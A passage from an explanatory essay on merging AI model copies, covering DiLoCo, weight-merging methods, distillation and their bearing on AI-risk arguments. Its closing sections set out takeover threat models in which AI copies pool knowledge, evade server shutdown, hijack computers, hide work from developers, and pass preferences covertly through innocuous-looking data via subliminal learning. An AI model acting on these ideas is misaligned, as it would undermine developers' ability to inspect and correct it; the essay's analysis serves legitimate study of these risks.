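| How the model trained after the shared steps | Amount of text | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, averaging gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
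| Eight copies, DiLoCo every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The last row is the most interesting comparison for the merging debate because it shows how much a single mind would gain from as much experience as eight copies had, taken in sequence. DiLoCo achieved 80% of that improvement in an eighth of the time. Sorting the text by subject did no lasting harm, since copies that received random text ended at 15.08, slightly worse than the copies with separate subjects.

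Adding more copies helped much less. Perplexity was 15.18 with four copies, 14.91 with 16, and 14.96 with 64. Each copy did the same amount of training, so the 64 copies had eight times as much combined experience as the eight copies, but the merged model was hardly better. It was still worse than the single copy that had trained eight times as long. This may be partly because a model with 150 million weights had little room left to improve. But if larger models behave at all similarly, a million copies in Steinhardt's estimate can't count as a million times as much learning.

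The gap between rounds mattered less. Douillard and colleagues tried gaps from 50 to 2,000 steps, and lengthening the gap from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Each copy processed about half a million tokens per step, which would take 17 hours at Steinhardt's estimate of human thinking speed, so 500 steps correspond to almost a year of continuous thinking. The comparison is rough, because an assistant could take many smaller steps on the same amount of text and drift further. Even so, copies that synchronised every hour or so, as Bostrom imagined, would probably have little time to drift apart.

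### Larger models and looser synchronisation

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion weights. They kept the total amount of text fixed and divided it among the copies, so their results measure what a model loses when its training is split among several copies. The copies synchronised every 30 steps.

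| Weights in the model | Ordinary parallel training | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

The figures are losses. DiLoCo with one copy has nothing to average, yet it beats ordinary training at every size, so some of the method's success comes from momentum. The one-copy column is therefore the fairer baseline for judging how much splitting the work raises the loss. Compared with one copy, eight copies raise the loss by 4% for the smallest model and about 1.5% for the model with 2.4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, two copies match the loss of a single copy to three decimal places, and four copies raise it by about 0.5%.

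Merging thus raises the loss less as models get larger, which is encouraging for Hinton's argument because the models it concerns would be far larger still. The increase grows with the number of copies. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results implies that each doubling of the number of copies adds about 0.8% to the loss. At a million copies, the loss would be 17% higher than with one copy, but this is very weak evidence because the formula was fitted to at most eight copies.

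They also varied the gap between synchronisations from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronising at every step did worst. Among the other gaps, longer ones gave higher losses, but the increase was smaller for larger models. In a simulation of a model with 405 billion weights, ordinary parallel training needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy half the time. Synchronising every 300 steps reduced this to 0.7 gigabits per second.

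More recent work no longer requires all copies to synchronise together. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one fragment at each step, in rotation. The eight copies never waited for each other. If one failed, the server continued with the rest, and the failed copy caught up later.

A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text by ordinary parallel training, averaged 70.1 on a set of text tests and 58.7 on tests with images. Training with decoupled copies gave scores of 69.8 and 58.8. The two methods also had matching results for a model with 9 billion weights. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, the decoupled system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, and its test scores hardly changed.

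The server has to combine several copies at a time. In a test with processors of different speeds, the image score was 37.6 when the server waited for all eight copies, but 25.7 when it updated the model as soon as any one copy was ready. Waiting briefly for a few more copies brought the score back up to 37.0 without leaving any processors idle.

The Google team also replaced the plain average of the changes. When copies learn different things, their changes point in different directions and partly cancel. The average of two equally long changes at right angles is 71% as long as either, and the average of a million such changes is a thousandth as long. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* averages the lengths and directions separately, which can keep the combined step from shrinking. The team reports that this helps most when there are many copies.

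*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops exact synchronisation. The copies exchange weights in ways that keep them close together without making them all identical, and the results range from comparable with DiLoCo's to nearly the same. Starting every round with identical weights is therefore convenient but not essential, as long as the copies stay close.

None of these methods has removed the basic trade-off. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the worse results from longer gaps to copies drifting further apart, which makes their average change a worse substitute for the update that closely synchronised training would have made. The experiments have also not come much closer to a million copies. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the timing of the rounds during training. Its main experiments again use eight copies, and a larger one uses 16. Its DiLoCo baseline, with 215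 million weights and a round every 500 steps, reached a loss of 2.802.

### Learning from use

All these language models learned from prepared text, where every prediction can be checked against the actual next token. A deployed assistant has less reliable feedback. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and a user who confidently corrects the assistant may be wrong. Averaging what a million copies have learned reduces the effect of random errors in this feedback, but it preserves any error that most users make.

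Some deployed systems have learned from use across many copies. For instance, Google has used federated learning to improve word predictions on its phone keyboard. The keyboard model is small and has a narrow job, and continual learning seems to work best for narrow jobs. Baseten (2026), a company that sells services for running AI models, considers continual learning essentially solved for tasks such as summarising documents or extracting data, where companies already collect examples continuously and can keep fine-tuning on them. It argues that the same approach is much harder for a general model, because remembering becomes more difficult as the range of things to remember grows.

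Developers of general assistants have usually fixed the weights before release and put what they learn from users into a later version. It is unclear from public evidence whether any general assistant in 2026 continuously updates its weights from its copies' work. A developer that wanted this would have little need to average weight changes, because it usually has the conversations on its own servers already, subject to its privacy rules, and can train one model on the useful ones and copy the result. Averaging is more attractive when the data has to stay where it is, as on the phones, or when there is too much of it for one cluster to process.

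## Folding specialised copies back into one model

In the most ambitious recent version of the merging claim, each copy does a different job and a central model later takes back what all of them have learned. These copies would grow further apart than copies that average their weights every few hundred steps, which stay fairly similar. Researchers have tested a simpler version by merging the weights of models that specialised separately. The merged models are usually decent generalists but perform worse than the specialists, slightly in some fields and badly in others. Some developers merge weights anyway, while others use the specialists to train a single model.

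### Patel's automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* imagines Google after AIs have replaced all its staff. Patel calls the central model "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive has to rely on filtered reports about what hundreds of teams are doing. Mega-Sundar would constantly send out specialised copies of itself to write code, talk to customers and run data centres, and reabsorb what they learned.

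Patel compares merging what the copies learn to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but he expects something more efficient than averaging updates. The copies might write summaries of what they had learned or share their internal representations. Specific insights might also be added directly to the central model through "surgical modification of the weights". Patel concludes that the firm would perfectly preserve all of its copies' tacit knowledge, the kind that people find hard to put into words.

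He introduces all this as speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. That figure covers the whole description, including how the firm copies and manages its workers, so he may be more confident about the merging part.

Merging is in one respect harder in Patel's version than in Hinton's, where the agents are identical. Patel's are distilled, which normally means they are smaller models that learned by imitating the central one. He expects them to specialise because complex skills seem to take up a lot of weights. Facts take up so little space that even a copy specialised in plumbing could keep most of what is known about physics. But a smaller model's weights don't correspond to the central model's, so nobody could simply average the two. The central model would also need enough room for all the skills that take up too many weights to include in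 every copy.

### What the copies would have to learn first

Merging is useful only if the copies have learned something worth keeping. In June 2025, Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that language models don't improve with practice the way employees do. A model may pick up an editor's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

Patel compares the usual remedy, written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never played either. No notes would be good enough. He expects text summaries of experience to be similarly brittle outside software engineering. Even in programming, he found that Anthropic's tool Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement after summarising its session, because the summary had left out the reason for it. This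 counts against the first of his own three routes.

He still thought pooling would be enormously important once models could learn on the job. Copies would work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He thought such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person.

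By the end of that year Patel had a more specific mechanism in mind but expected less from it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do specialised jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which distils it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would find anything important that the others had missed. DiLoCo's results were similar on a much smaller scale, with 64 copies doing no better than 16.

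In November 2026, Patel sharply shortened his forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. AI's progress in mathematics and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research helped change his mind. He argues that AI research suits current models because so much of it is trying things and checking whether a number improves.

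Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that models still lack basic learning capabilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects AIs that are good at AI research to come first and to produce more general systems soon afterwards. If he is right, AI could reach superhuman research ability before any firm has merged what its AI copies learn on the job.

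### Adding up weight changes

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define model merging as combining the weights of several networks into one model without additional training. The usual alternatives are to run all the specialists together or to retrain one model on everything. Most merging methods for models with a common base are variations on

*w*_merged = *w*₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

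where *w*₀ is the base model, each τ is one specialist's weight change and each λ is a scale that determines how strongly to apply it. With *n* specialists and every λ set to 1/*n*, the formula gives the plain average. With every λ set to 1, it adds up the changes in full. A negative λ subtracts a change, which can make a model forget something.

Suppose the base model has three weights, all zero. Training one copy on law changes them by (4, 0, 2), and training another on medicine changes them by (0, 4, −2). The average change is (2, 2, 0). Averaging halves the changes to the first two weights, each of which changed in only one copy. The third weight returns to zero because its two changes cancel out.

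To see how this affects the exam results, call the three weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the law mark is 2*a* + *c*, the medical mark is 2*b* − *c*, and training aims for exactly 10 in each. Training in small steps on one subject then produces the changes above.

| Model | Weights | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Law assistant | (4, 0, 2) | 10 | −2 |
| Medical assistant | (0, 4, −2) | −2 | 10 |
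| Average of the two changes | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the two changes | (4, 4, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Copies that average after every training step | (5, 5, 0) | 10 | 10 |

Training stopped raising the law assistant's *a* at 4 because *c* supplied the rest of its mark. The merger then removed *c*, and no further training followed to make up for it. Copies that are averaged after every step don't have this problem. Averaging cancels their disagreement each time, but the next step starts from the shared weights, where the marks are still too low, so training keeps raising *a* and *b* until both reach 5.

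In this example, a scale of 1.25 would also give (5, 5, 0). Someone would have to find that number by testing merged models on both exams. A network with billions of weights generally has no single scale that suits every skill. Adding up the changes also exaggerates any lesson that both assistants learned, as it does with identical copies.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) notes that the reasons merging works in practice remain poorly understood. Researchers found the main methods largely by experiment. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average several fine-tuned versions of one model, and found that the average generalised better than a single version. At about the same time, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues developed task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts weight changes.

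TIES-Merging followed in 2023 as an attempt to handle conflicts between the specialists' changes. It discards each specialist's smallest changes, calculates whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly increases or mostly decreases, and drops those in the opposite direction. If the medical assistant in the example had changed its third weight by −3, TIES would keep the −3 and drop the law assistant's 2. This prevents the law assistant's change from partly cancelling the medical one, but the merged model loses the law assistant's contribution to that weight.

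Most of these early tests used models that are small by current standards. A 2024 paper, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale*, merged up to eight specialists built from Google's PaLM models, each with up to 64 billion weights. It found that merging worked better with larger models and that the choice of method mattered less for them. It also found that a model merged from eight large specialists often handled unfamiliar tasks better than one model trained on all eight tasks.

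### What another specialist adds

The largest study so far is *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 10,866 merged models. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At each size they fine-tuned nine specialists, five in branches of mathematics and one each in physics, chemistry, biology and programming. They then merged groups of one to nine specialists and measured how well each merged model predicted text from all nine fields.

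The average loss for *k* specialists closely followed the formula

*L*(*k*) = *L*_∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *L*_∞ is the loss that the merged model approaches as more specialists join, *A* determines how much there is to gain by adding them, and *b* is a small correction. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that all nine gave, and six gave about 90%. Because the curve is so regular, Wang and colleagues could predict the rest of it from mergers of one, two and four specialists. The same formula fitted Llama and Gemma models, and it still held for a Llama model when the researchers extended the pool to 16 specialists, including ones in Japanese and medicine.

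They also derived the 1/*k* pattern from theory. For a model with one weight, let the specialists' changes have an average of μ and a variance of σ², and let the loss at the base model have slope *g* and curvature *h*. The average of *k* randomly chosen changes still has an expected value of μ, but its variance is only σ²/*k*. The expected loss of the merged model, with every change at a scale of 1/*k*, is therefore approximately

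*L*(*w*₀) + *g*μ + ½*h*μ² + *h*σ²/(2*k*)

Only the last term depends on *k*, so adding another specialist helps by bringing the merged weights closer to what they would be if every specialist's changes were averaged.

The results suggest that the specialists had a lot in common. Groups of six captured 90% of the improvement, even though each group left out the specialists for three of the nine fields. Five of the fields were branches of mathematics, so some overlap is expected. One model, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote all the solutions in the training data, so all nine specialists may have been learning its way of working through a problem as well as their own subjects. Two specialists that had spent a year working in different places, one in a law firm and the other in a hospital, would probably have less in common.

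Wang and colleagues also compared merging with fine-tuning one model on all nine fields. They report that the merged models approach the fine-tuned model's performance and that merging takes negligible computing once the specialists exist. The choice of merging method made little difference, as the four they tried performed within about 2% of each other with 32 billion weights and eight specialists.

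They conclude that larger models are easier to merge. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss fell from 0.739 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Part of that drop is unrelated to merging, because larger models predict text better anyway. When tested on ordinary questions instead of text prediction, the Llama models improved quickly up to about three specialists and then levelled off.

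### Comparing the merged model with each specialist

An average score across fields can hide a complete failure in one of them. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) checks for such failures by comparing the merged model with each specialist on that specialist's own task. The researchers fine-tuned eight models of different sizes and designs on eight tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests, then merged each model's eight specialists.

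Plain averaging lowered accuracy by 13.7% to 29.0% of the specialists' scores, depending on the model, and no other method solved the problem. The results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, given as percentages of correct answers, show how uneven the losses were.

| Task | Specialist | Average of eight | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| MNLI: does one sentence support or contradict another? | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
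| MRPC: do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 |
| QQP: are two users asking the same question? | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RTE: does one statement follow from another? | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| WNLI: does the sentence still hold with its pronoun replaced? | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 |

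On four of the tasks, the average of the eight specialists scored at least about 95% as high as the specialist for that task. Going by the three-weight example, we might expect a considerably worse result, because averaging applies only an eighth of each specialist's change. The base model could presumably do some of these tasks already, and several of them need similar skills.

The worst result, 19.7% on WNLI, is far below what guessing would achieve, because each question has two possible answers. Reversing every answer would raise the merged model's score to 80.3%, slightly better than the specialist's. Similarly, the Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored 12.7% after merging, which would be 87.3% with the answers reversed, compared with 84.5% for its specialist. These models seem to have kept the skill but attached the wrong labels to their answers. One possible cause is that GLUE's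 data files use 1 for "follows" in WNLI but 0 for "follows" in RTE, a very similar test.

WNLI also has only 71 test questions, yet it accounts for more than half of the average loss in this model. When WNLI is included, the averaged Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights lose 13.7%, 17.4% and 19.0% of their specialists' accuracy, which makes merging appear to get much harder as models grow. Without WNLI, they would lose 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%.

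The failure on QQP looks more serious. With all five merging methods, the 7-billion-weight model scored exactly 63.2%, about what it would score by answering "no" to every question, so it had probably stopped telling the pairs apart.

Cao and colleagues found worse results in a more varied collection. They took 64 specialists fine-tuned from the language model Mistral 7B and merged 25 random groups of eight. The worst loss was more than 30% in about two-thirds of the groups, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original specialists.

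They then looked for a way to predict which mergers would fail. The damage correlated strongly with how differently the specialists represented the tasks internally, but hardly at all with measures of conflict between their weight changes, such as how often two specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions. The three-number example therefore illustrates how a merger can lose information, but it is little help in predicting which mergers will.

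To explain this, they treat each specialist's representation as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. A merged model has to settle on some point in between, and if the specialists' points are far apart, no compromise will be close to all of them. With Δ for the greatest distance between any two points, Cao and colleagues give the smallest achievable squared error as

Δ² · *d* / (2(*d* + 1))

which approaches Δ²/2 when there are many dimensions. They present this as a limit for every method that mixes the specialists, but it appears to be the worst case. With two specialists, the halfway point is Δ/2 from each, so the squared error is only Δ²/4. With eight specialists all equally far from each other, it is 7/16 of Δ². On this measure a compromise gets harder as more specialists join, though most of the extra difficulty comes with the first few.

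### Merging whatever is available

Each specialist in these studies had a clear job. Patel's firm would also have to merge copies whose jobs overlapped or conflicted, such as a salesperson who learned to promise early delivery and an engineer who learned never to. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) comes closer to this situation. The researchers collected 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. The fine-tunes had various purposes, and nobody had designed them to fit together. The researchers merged random groups of two to 12 and gave the results 16 general tests.

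Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods tested, reliably produced a model better than both the base model and every fine-tune that went into it. It did so by adding each fine-tune's changes at full strength, and the results improved with more fine-tunes. So the fine-tunes contained complementary knowledge, but the average gain was generally less than 1%.

TIES stayed very close to the base model because Hitit and colleagues set it to keep only the largest 10% of each fine-tune's changes and then apply the combined result at a tenth of its strength. The more recent methods, which try to separate the directions that matter for each task, mostly brought no notable improvement either.

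These results can be reconciled with the scaling law. Wang and colleagues compared larger mergers with smaller ones, on closely related subjects. Their merged models improved because a group of specialists covers nine fields better than one specialist does. Cao and colleagues compared each merged model with the best available specialist for every task, a much harder standard. The first result could satisfy a firm that wanted a competent generalist, but Patel's central model is supposed to know everything its copies know.

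Neither kind of test includes a problem that requires two kinds of expertise, such as a drug interaction that shifts legal liability to the manufacturer. A merged assistant might do better on such a problem than either specialist, even if it was slightly worse at both law and medicine.

### Merging and distillation in practice

The Canadian company Cohere built Command A, a commercial model released in 2025, by fine-tuning separate specialists in fields such as programming, mathematics and safety, merging their weights and then training the merged model further. Hitit and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a merged model can keep much of each specialist's performance in its own field but doesn't outperform the specialist there.

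The further training repairs the damage done by merging. In the three-weight example, a developer who added the two changes would start from 8 marks out of 10 in each subject, and a little more training on both subjects would take the weights from (4, 4, 0) to (5, 5, 0). Merging would still save most of the work. It also let Cohere's specialist teams work separately and contribute to the same model.

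The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to build its V3.2 model, according to its December 2025 technical report. It trained several specialists from the same base model, in fields including mathematics, competitive programming and software tool use. Each went through extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that score well. The specialists then generated examples to train a single model. DeepSeek reports that this model was only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, described a similar process in 2025 for GLM-4.5, with specialists in reasoning, chat and agent tasks.

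Distillation avoids the problem in the example by merging the specialists through ordinary training. A new model is trained on the law assistant's answers to legal questions together with the medical assistant's answers to medical ones. It can therefore reach (5, 5, 0) without anyone combining the specialists' weights. The specialists could differ in size or design, so this would work for Patel's small distilled copies.

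Distillation takes more computing than adding up weight changes, because the specialists have to write the answers and the new model has to train on them. It also passes on only what the answers reveal. If nobody asks the medical assistant about a rare side effect, the new model won't learn about it. Developers can also combine the two methods. Hitit and colleagues mention a team that merged models with different objectives to make a strong teacher, then distilled that teacher into another model.

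This practice most supports a modified version of the first of Patel's three routes. The specialists pass on what they have learned as text, but as many worked examples instead of a summary, and the central model trains on the text instead of just reading it. This partly answers the saxophone objection, because training gives the model practice. The method also closely resembles the batch distillation that Millidge suggested. The main difference is that DeepSeek's specialists learned from tasks its researchers had prepared, while Millidge's agents would have learned from their jobs.

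Sharing internal states would help while the copies were connected, but it would leave the central model's weights unchanged. Cohere's method changes the weights directly, but it is far from surgical, since it combines whole specialists without identifying which weights hold which skill. Cao and colleagues found that measurements of conflicting weights did not predict which mergers would fail, so a firm would probably struggle to insert one insight without disturbing others.

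Distillation would also be difficult at the scale Patel describes. If a million copies each wrote a thousand 1,000-token examples, they would produce a trillion tokens, as much text as Google's team used to train its 5-billion-weight model from scratch. The firm would have to choose which examples to train the central model on, and would leave out some of what the copies had learned.

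## What merging adds to the case for catastrophe

Patel's firm would pool what its copies learn in order to make money. The worry in AI risk is that a population of AIs could do the same and then use what it knows against us. Put together from several writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A single AI can match the best human experts at most intellectual work.
2. Very many copies of that AI can run at once.
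3. The copies pool what they learn, so each soon has any skill that one of them acquires.
4. The copies act together towards goals that conflict with ours.
5. Together, they could therefore overpower humanity.

Merging enters the argument at the third step. Without it, the argument still works but depends more on how capable each copy is and how many there are. Merging may also affect the fourth step, because recent experiments show that one model can pass its tendencies to another through data that seem unrelated to them.

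### Why each writer brought in pooling

Sotala compares digital minds with humanity by their "optimization power", meaning an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. This depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. Anything that adds to the digital minds' total optimization power counts as an advantage. The transfer of skills is one of about a dozen advantages in the paper. Others include faster hardware, freedom from human biases, and perfect co-operation between copies that have no self-interest.

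One objection to this picture is that companies, governments and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would only give us more of the same. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't speed up their thinking or give them new mental abilities. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and small groups inside it can capture it for their own purposes. A population of copies with the same goals would avoid being captured in this way, even if the copies didn't pool what they learned.

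Sotala also suggests that debates about digital minds may have paid too much attention to a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes a dominant power before people can react. Planning for a hard takeoff is cautious, since that scenario leaves the least time to prepare, but development over years or decades would be dangerous too. Digital minds might stay fairly weak for a long time and then gain a sudden advantage from a breakthrough in hardware or software. Rival coalitions might keep each other in check until something upset the balance. Pooling seems more important in these slower scenarios, because the copies could learn far more on the job in ten years than in a few hours.

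Bostrom used memory sharing in arguing that machines could become superintelligent. It is one of ten entries in a list, reproduced by AI Impacts, that is meant to give an inkling of how far a machine could surpass us. Goal coordination is a separate entry. Bostrom describes a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the trouble large human groups have in agreeing on a purpose. On this account, the copies work together because they started out the same, and would do so even if they never shared memories.

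Hinton sees pooling as a reason to think that digital computers may soon be much more intelligent than people. If a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, he thinks we probably couldn't stop it, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. Pooling supports only the claim that a superintelligence could take control, not that it would want to. Hinton even expects digital minds to be less prone to war than people, because they did not evolve.

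Steinhardt was worried about misuse. Con artists get good at deceiving people by practising on hundreds of them, and a model that learned from a million conversations at once could practise on far more. Someone could then use it to manipulate people one at a time or to write articles that sway public opinion. In this version, the AIs don't need to share goals of their own, because the person using them supplies the goal. Patel's essay on automated firms is instead about how such firms would work and why they would outcompete ordinary ones.

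### The case from numbers alone

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI that can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer. He supposes that it takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing that trained it would then be enough to run it for

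10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Its developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel had, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. (Steinhardt's estimate for 2030, which assumes a much smaller training run, comes to less than a hundredth of this.)

The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions of them. People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects that so many copies would find somewhere safe to run, for example by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them. He doesn't think it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AIs. If the AIs are willing to co-operate with each other against us, what matters is their total number and resources compared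 with ours.

None of this requires merging. In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. They would then learn from each other much as humans did in building a civilisation.

Without pooling, the argument's weak point is its first step, that each AI is as good as the best humans. The world's five billion or so working-age people have trained in thousands of occupations, and at first they would outnumber the copies by about 16 to one. If the original AI could already do all of those jobs, every copy could too, and the copies would have little need to pool what they learned. But if it has to learn many jobs by doing them, as Patel thought in 2025, the 300 million copies would all start as novices in those jobs. They could still specialise, as people do, but pooling would eventually let each copy do what any of them had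 learned to do, and the group could then move millions of copies to whichever job was most urgent.

So the more a single AI can do from the start, the less pooling adds to the case for catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start with a stronger AI than Karnofsky's in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Hiscott (2025) reports their argument that if anyone builds superhuman AI, we will lose control of it by default. An argument that starts from a superhuman AI can leave open whether it became superhuman through pooling, better algorithms or a larger training run. Patel, however, suggested in June 2025 that pooling what copies learn on the job could itself produce a superintelligence.

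### Retraining and notes as substitutes

Even where pooling matters, it doesn't require merging. As devrandom suggested, the developer could train one model on the copies' most useful work and copy the result to all of them. If the developer kept 1% of what the copies wrote and trained on it once, using three times as much computing per token as the copies used to write it, the training would add only about 3% to the computing the copies had used.

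Retraining may also work better than merging when the copies have learned a lot. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that specialists become harder to merge if they train for too long. When language specialists trained for 2,048 steps instead of 256, their average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every method the researchers tried.

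Without merging, AIs could still share many discoveries through written notes, and retraining could pass on skills that are hard to put into words. Both methods give people some chance to intervene. Developers can read the notes, and they usually run the training, so they decide what goes into it and can stop it if something looks wrong. AIs working against their developers would have to hide what they were doing or find their own computers.

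Merging could be more useful to AIs whose copies were scattered over many machines. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many personal computers as the best malware of the time had, and if personal computers became a hundred times more powerful. These copies might have no data centre in which to retrain a central model. They could each learn a little and average their changes, and DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation was designed for this kind of problem. But DiLoCo's copies had a reliable server to combine their work, while hijacked computers can drop out whenever their owners notice.

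### If goals travel with knowledge

The fourth step is that the copies share goals that conflict with ours. Sotala and Valpola thought merging could help a group act on such goals. In a large group, each member is tempted to leave the work to everyone else, because one person's effort hardly affects the result. If the members merged, each member's desires would match the group's. They could also be sure of each other's loyalty.

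This assumes that merging combines preferences as well as knowledge. Sotala and Valpola suggest at one point that copying part of a brain might transfer memories and skills without all the desires that went with them, but they leave open whether this is possible.

If AIs can transfer knowledge without transferring goals, groups of AIs with different goals could share nearly everything they know and remain rivals. Sotala and Valpola describe an extreme version in which only core preferences still distinguish the groups. Pooling knowledge would then make all the AIs more capable without uniting them. People might also be able to take useful knowledge from an AI they didn't trust without taking its goals.

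If merging always transfers preferences, it is riskier for the minds involved. An AI that cared about its goals would have a reason not to merge with one that had different goals. Even minds that thought they agreed might be mistaken. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism, then study the subject together and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They add that merging might also produce new preferences that nobody could have predicted.

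A developer would face a similar risk. If one copy picked up a harmful goal during its work, merging might spread that goal to the others. Shulman's method of resetting copies to a saved state avoids this by throwing away everything they learn.

Plain averaging offers some protection against unintended goals, because a goal that only one copy acquired almost disappears, as a rare skill does. But if that copy also learned a useful skill, the developer can't restore the skill by giving the copy more influence without also restoring the goal. Averaging offers no protection against a goal that most of the copies acquired, for example because they all received the same misleading feedback.

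### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. This weakens the argument that distillation is safer because people can inspect the text that one model writes to train another and remove anything suspicious.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and throw out every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

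The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the base model. A control student whose teacher had no such preference chose cats only 2.9% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the increase. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and for faces can also pass between models that process images.

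A made-up model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this could happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for cats equals *v*, and its answer in a number task equals *u* + *v*. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer cats raises its *v* to 2, which also changes its answer in the number task from 0 to 2.

The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to give the teacher's answer in the number task. Since *u* and *v* contribute equally to that answer, training raises them equally and stops when both reach 1. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, though its training data contained only numbers.

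The same training could have the opposite effect on a model of separate origin. Suppose its answer in the number task equals *u* − *v*. Learning to answer 2 would take *u* to 1 and *v* to −1, so this student would end up disliking cats. Training on the numbers passes on the preference only if the two models connect numbers and cats in the same way, which is much more likely if both were made from the same base model.

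Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with a common base but not, for instance, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues have since found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. Subliminal learning is therefore most likely where merging is easiest. Hinton's copies all come from one base model, and so did the specialists that DeepSeek distilled into V3.2.

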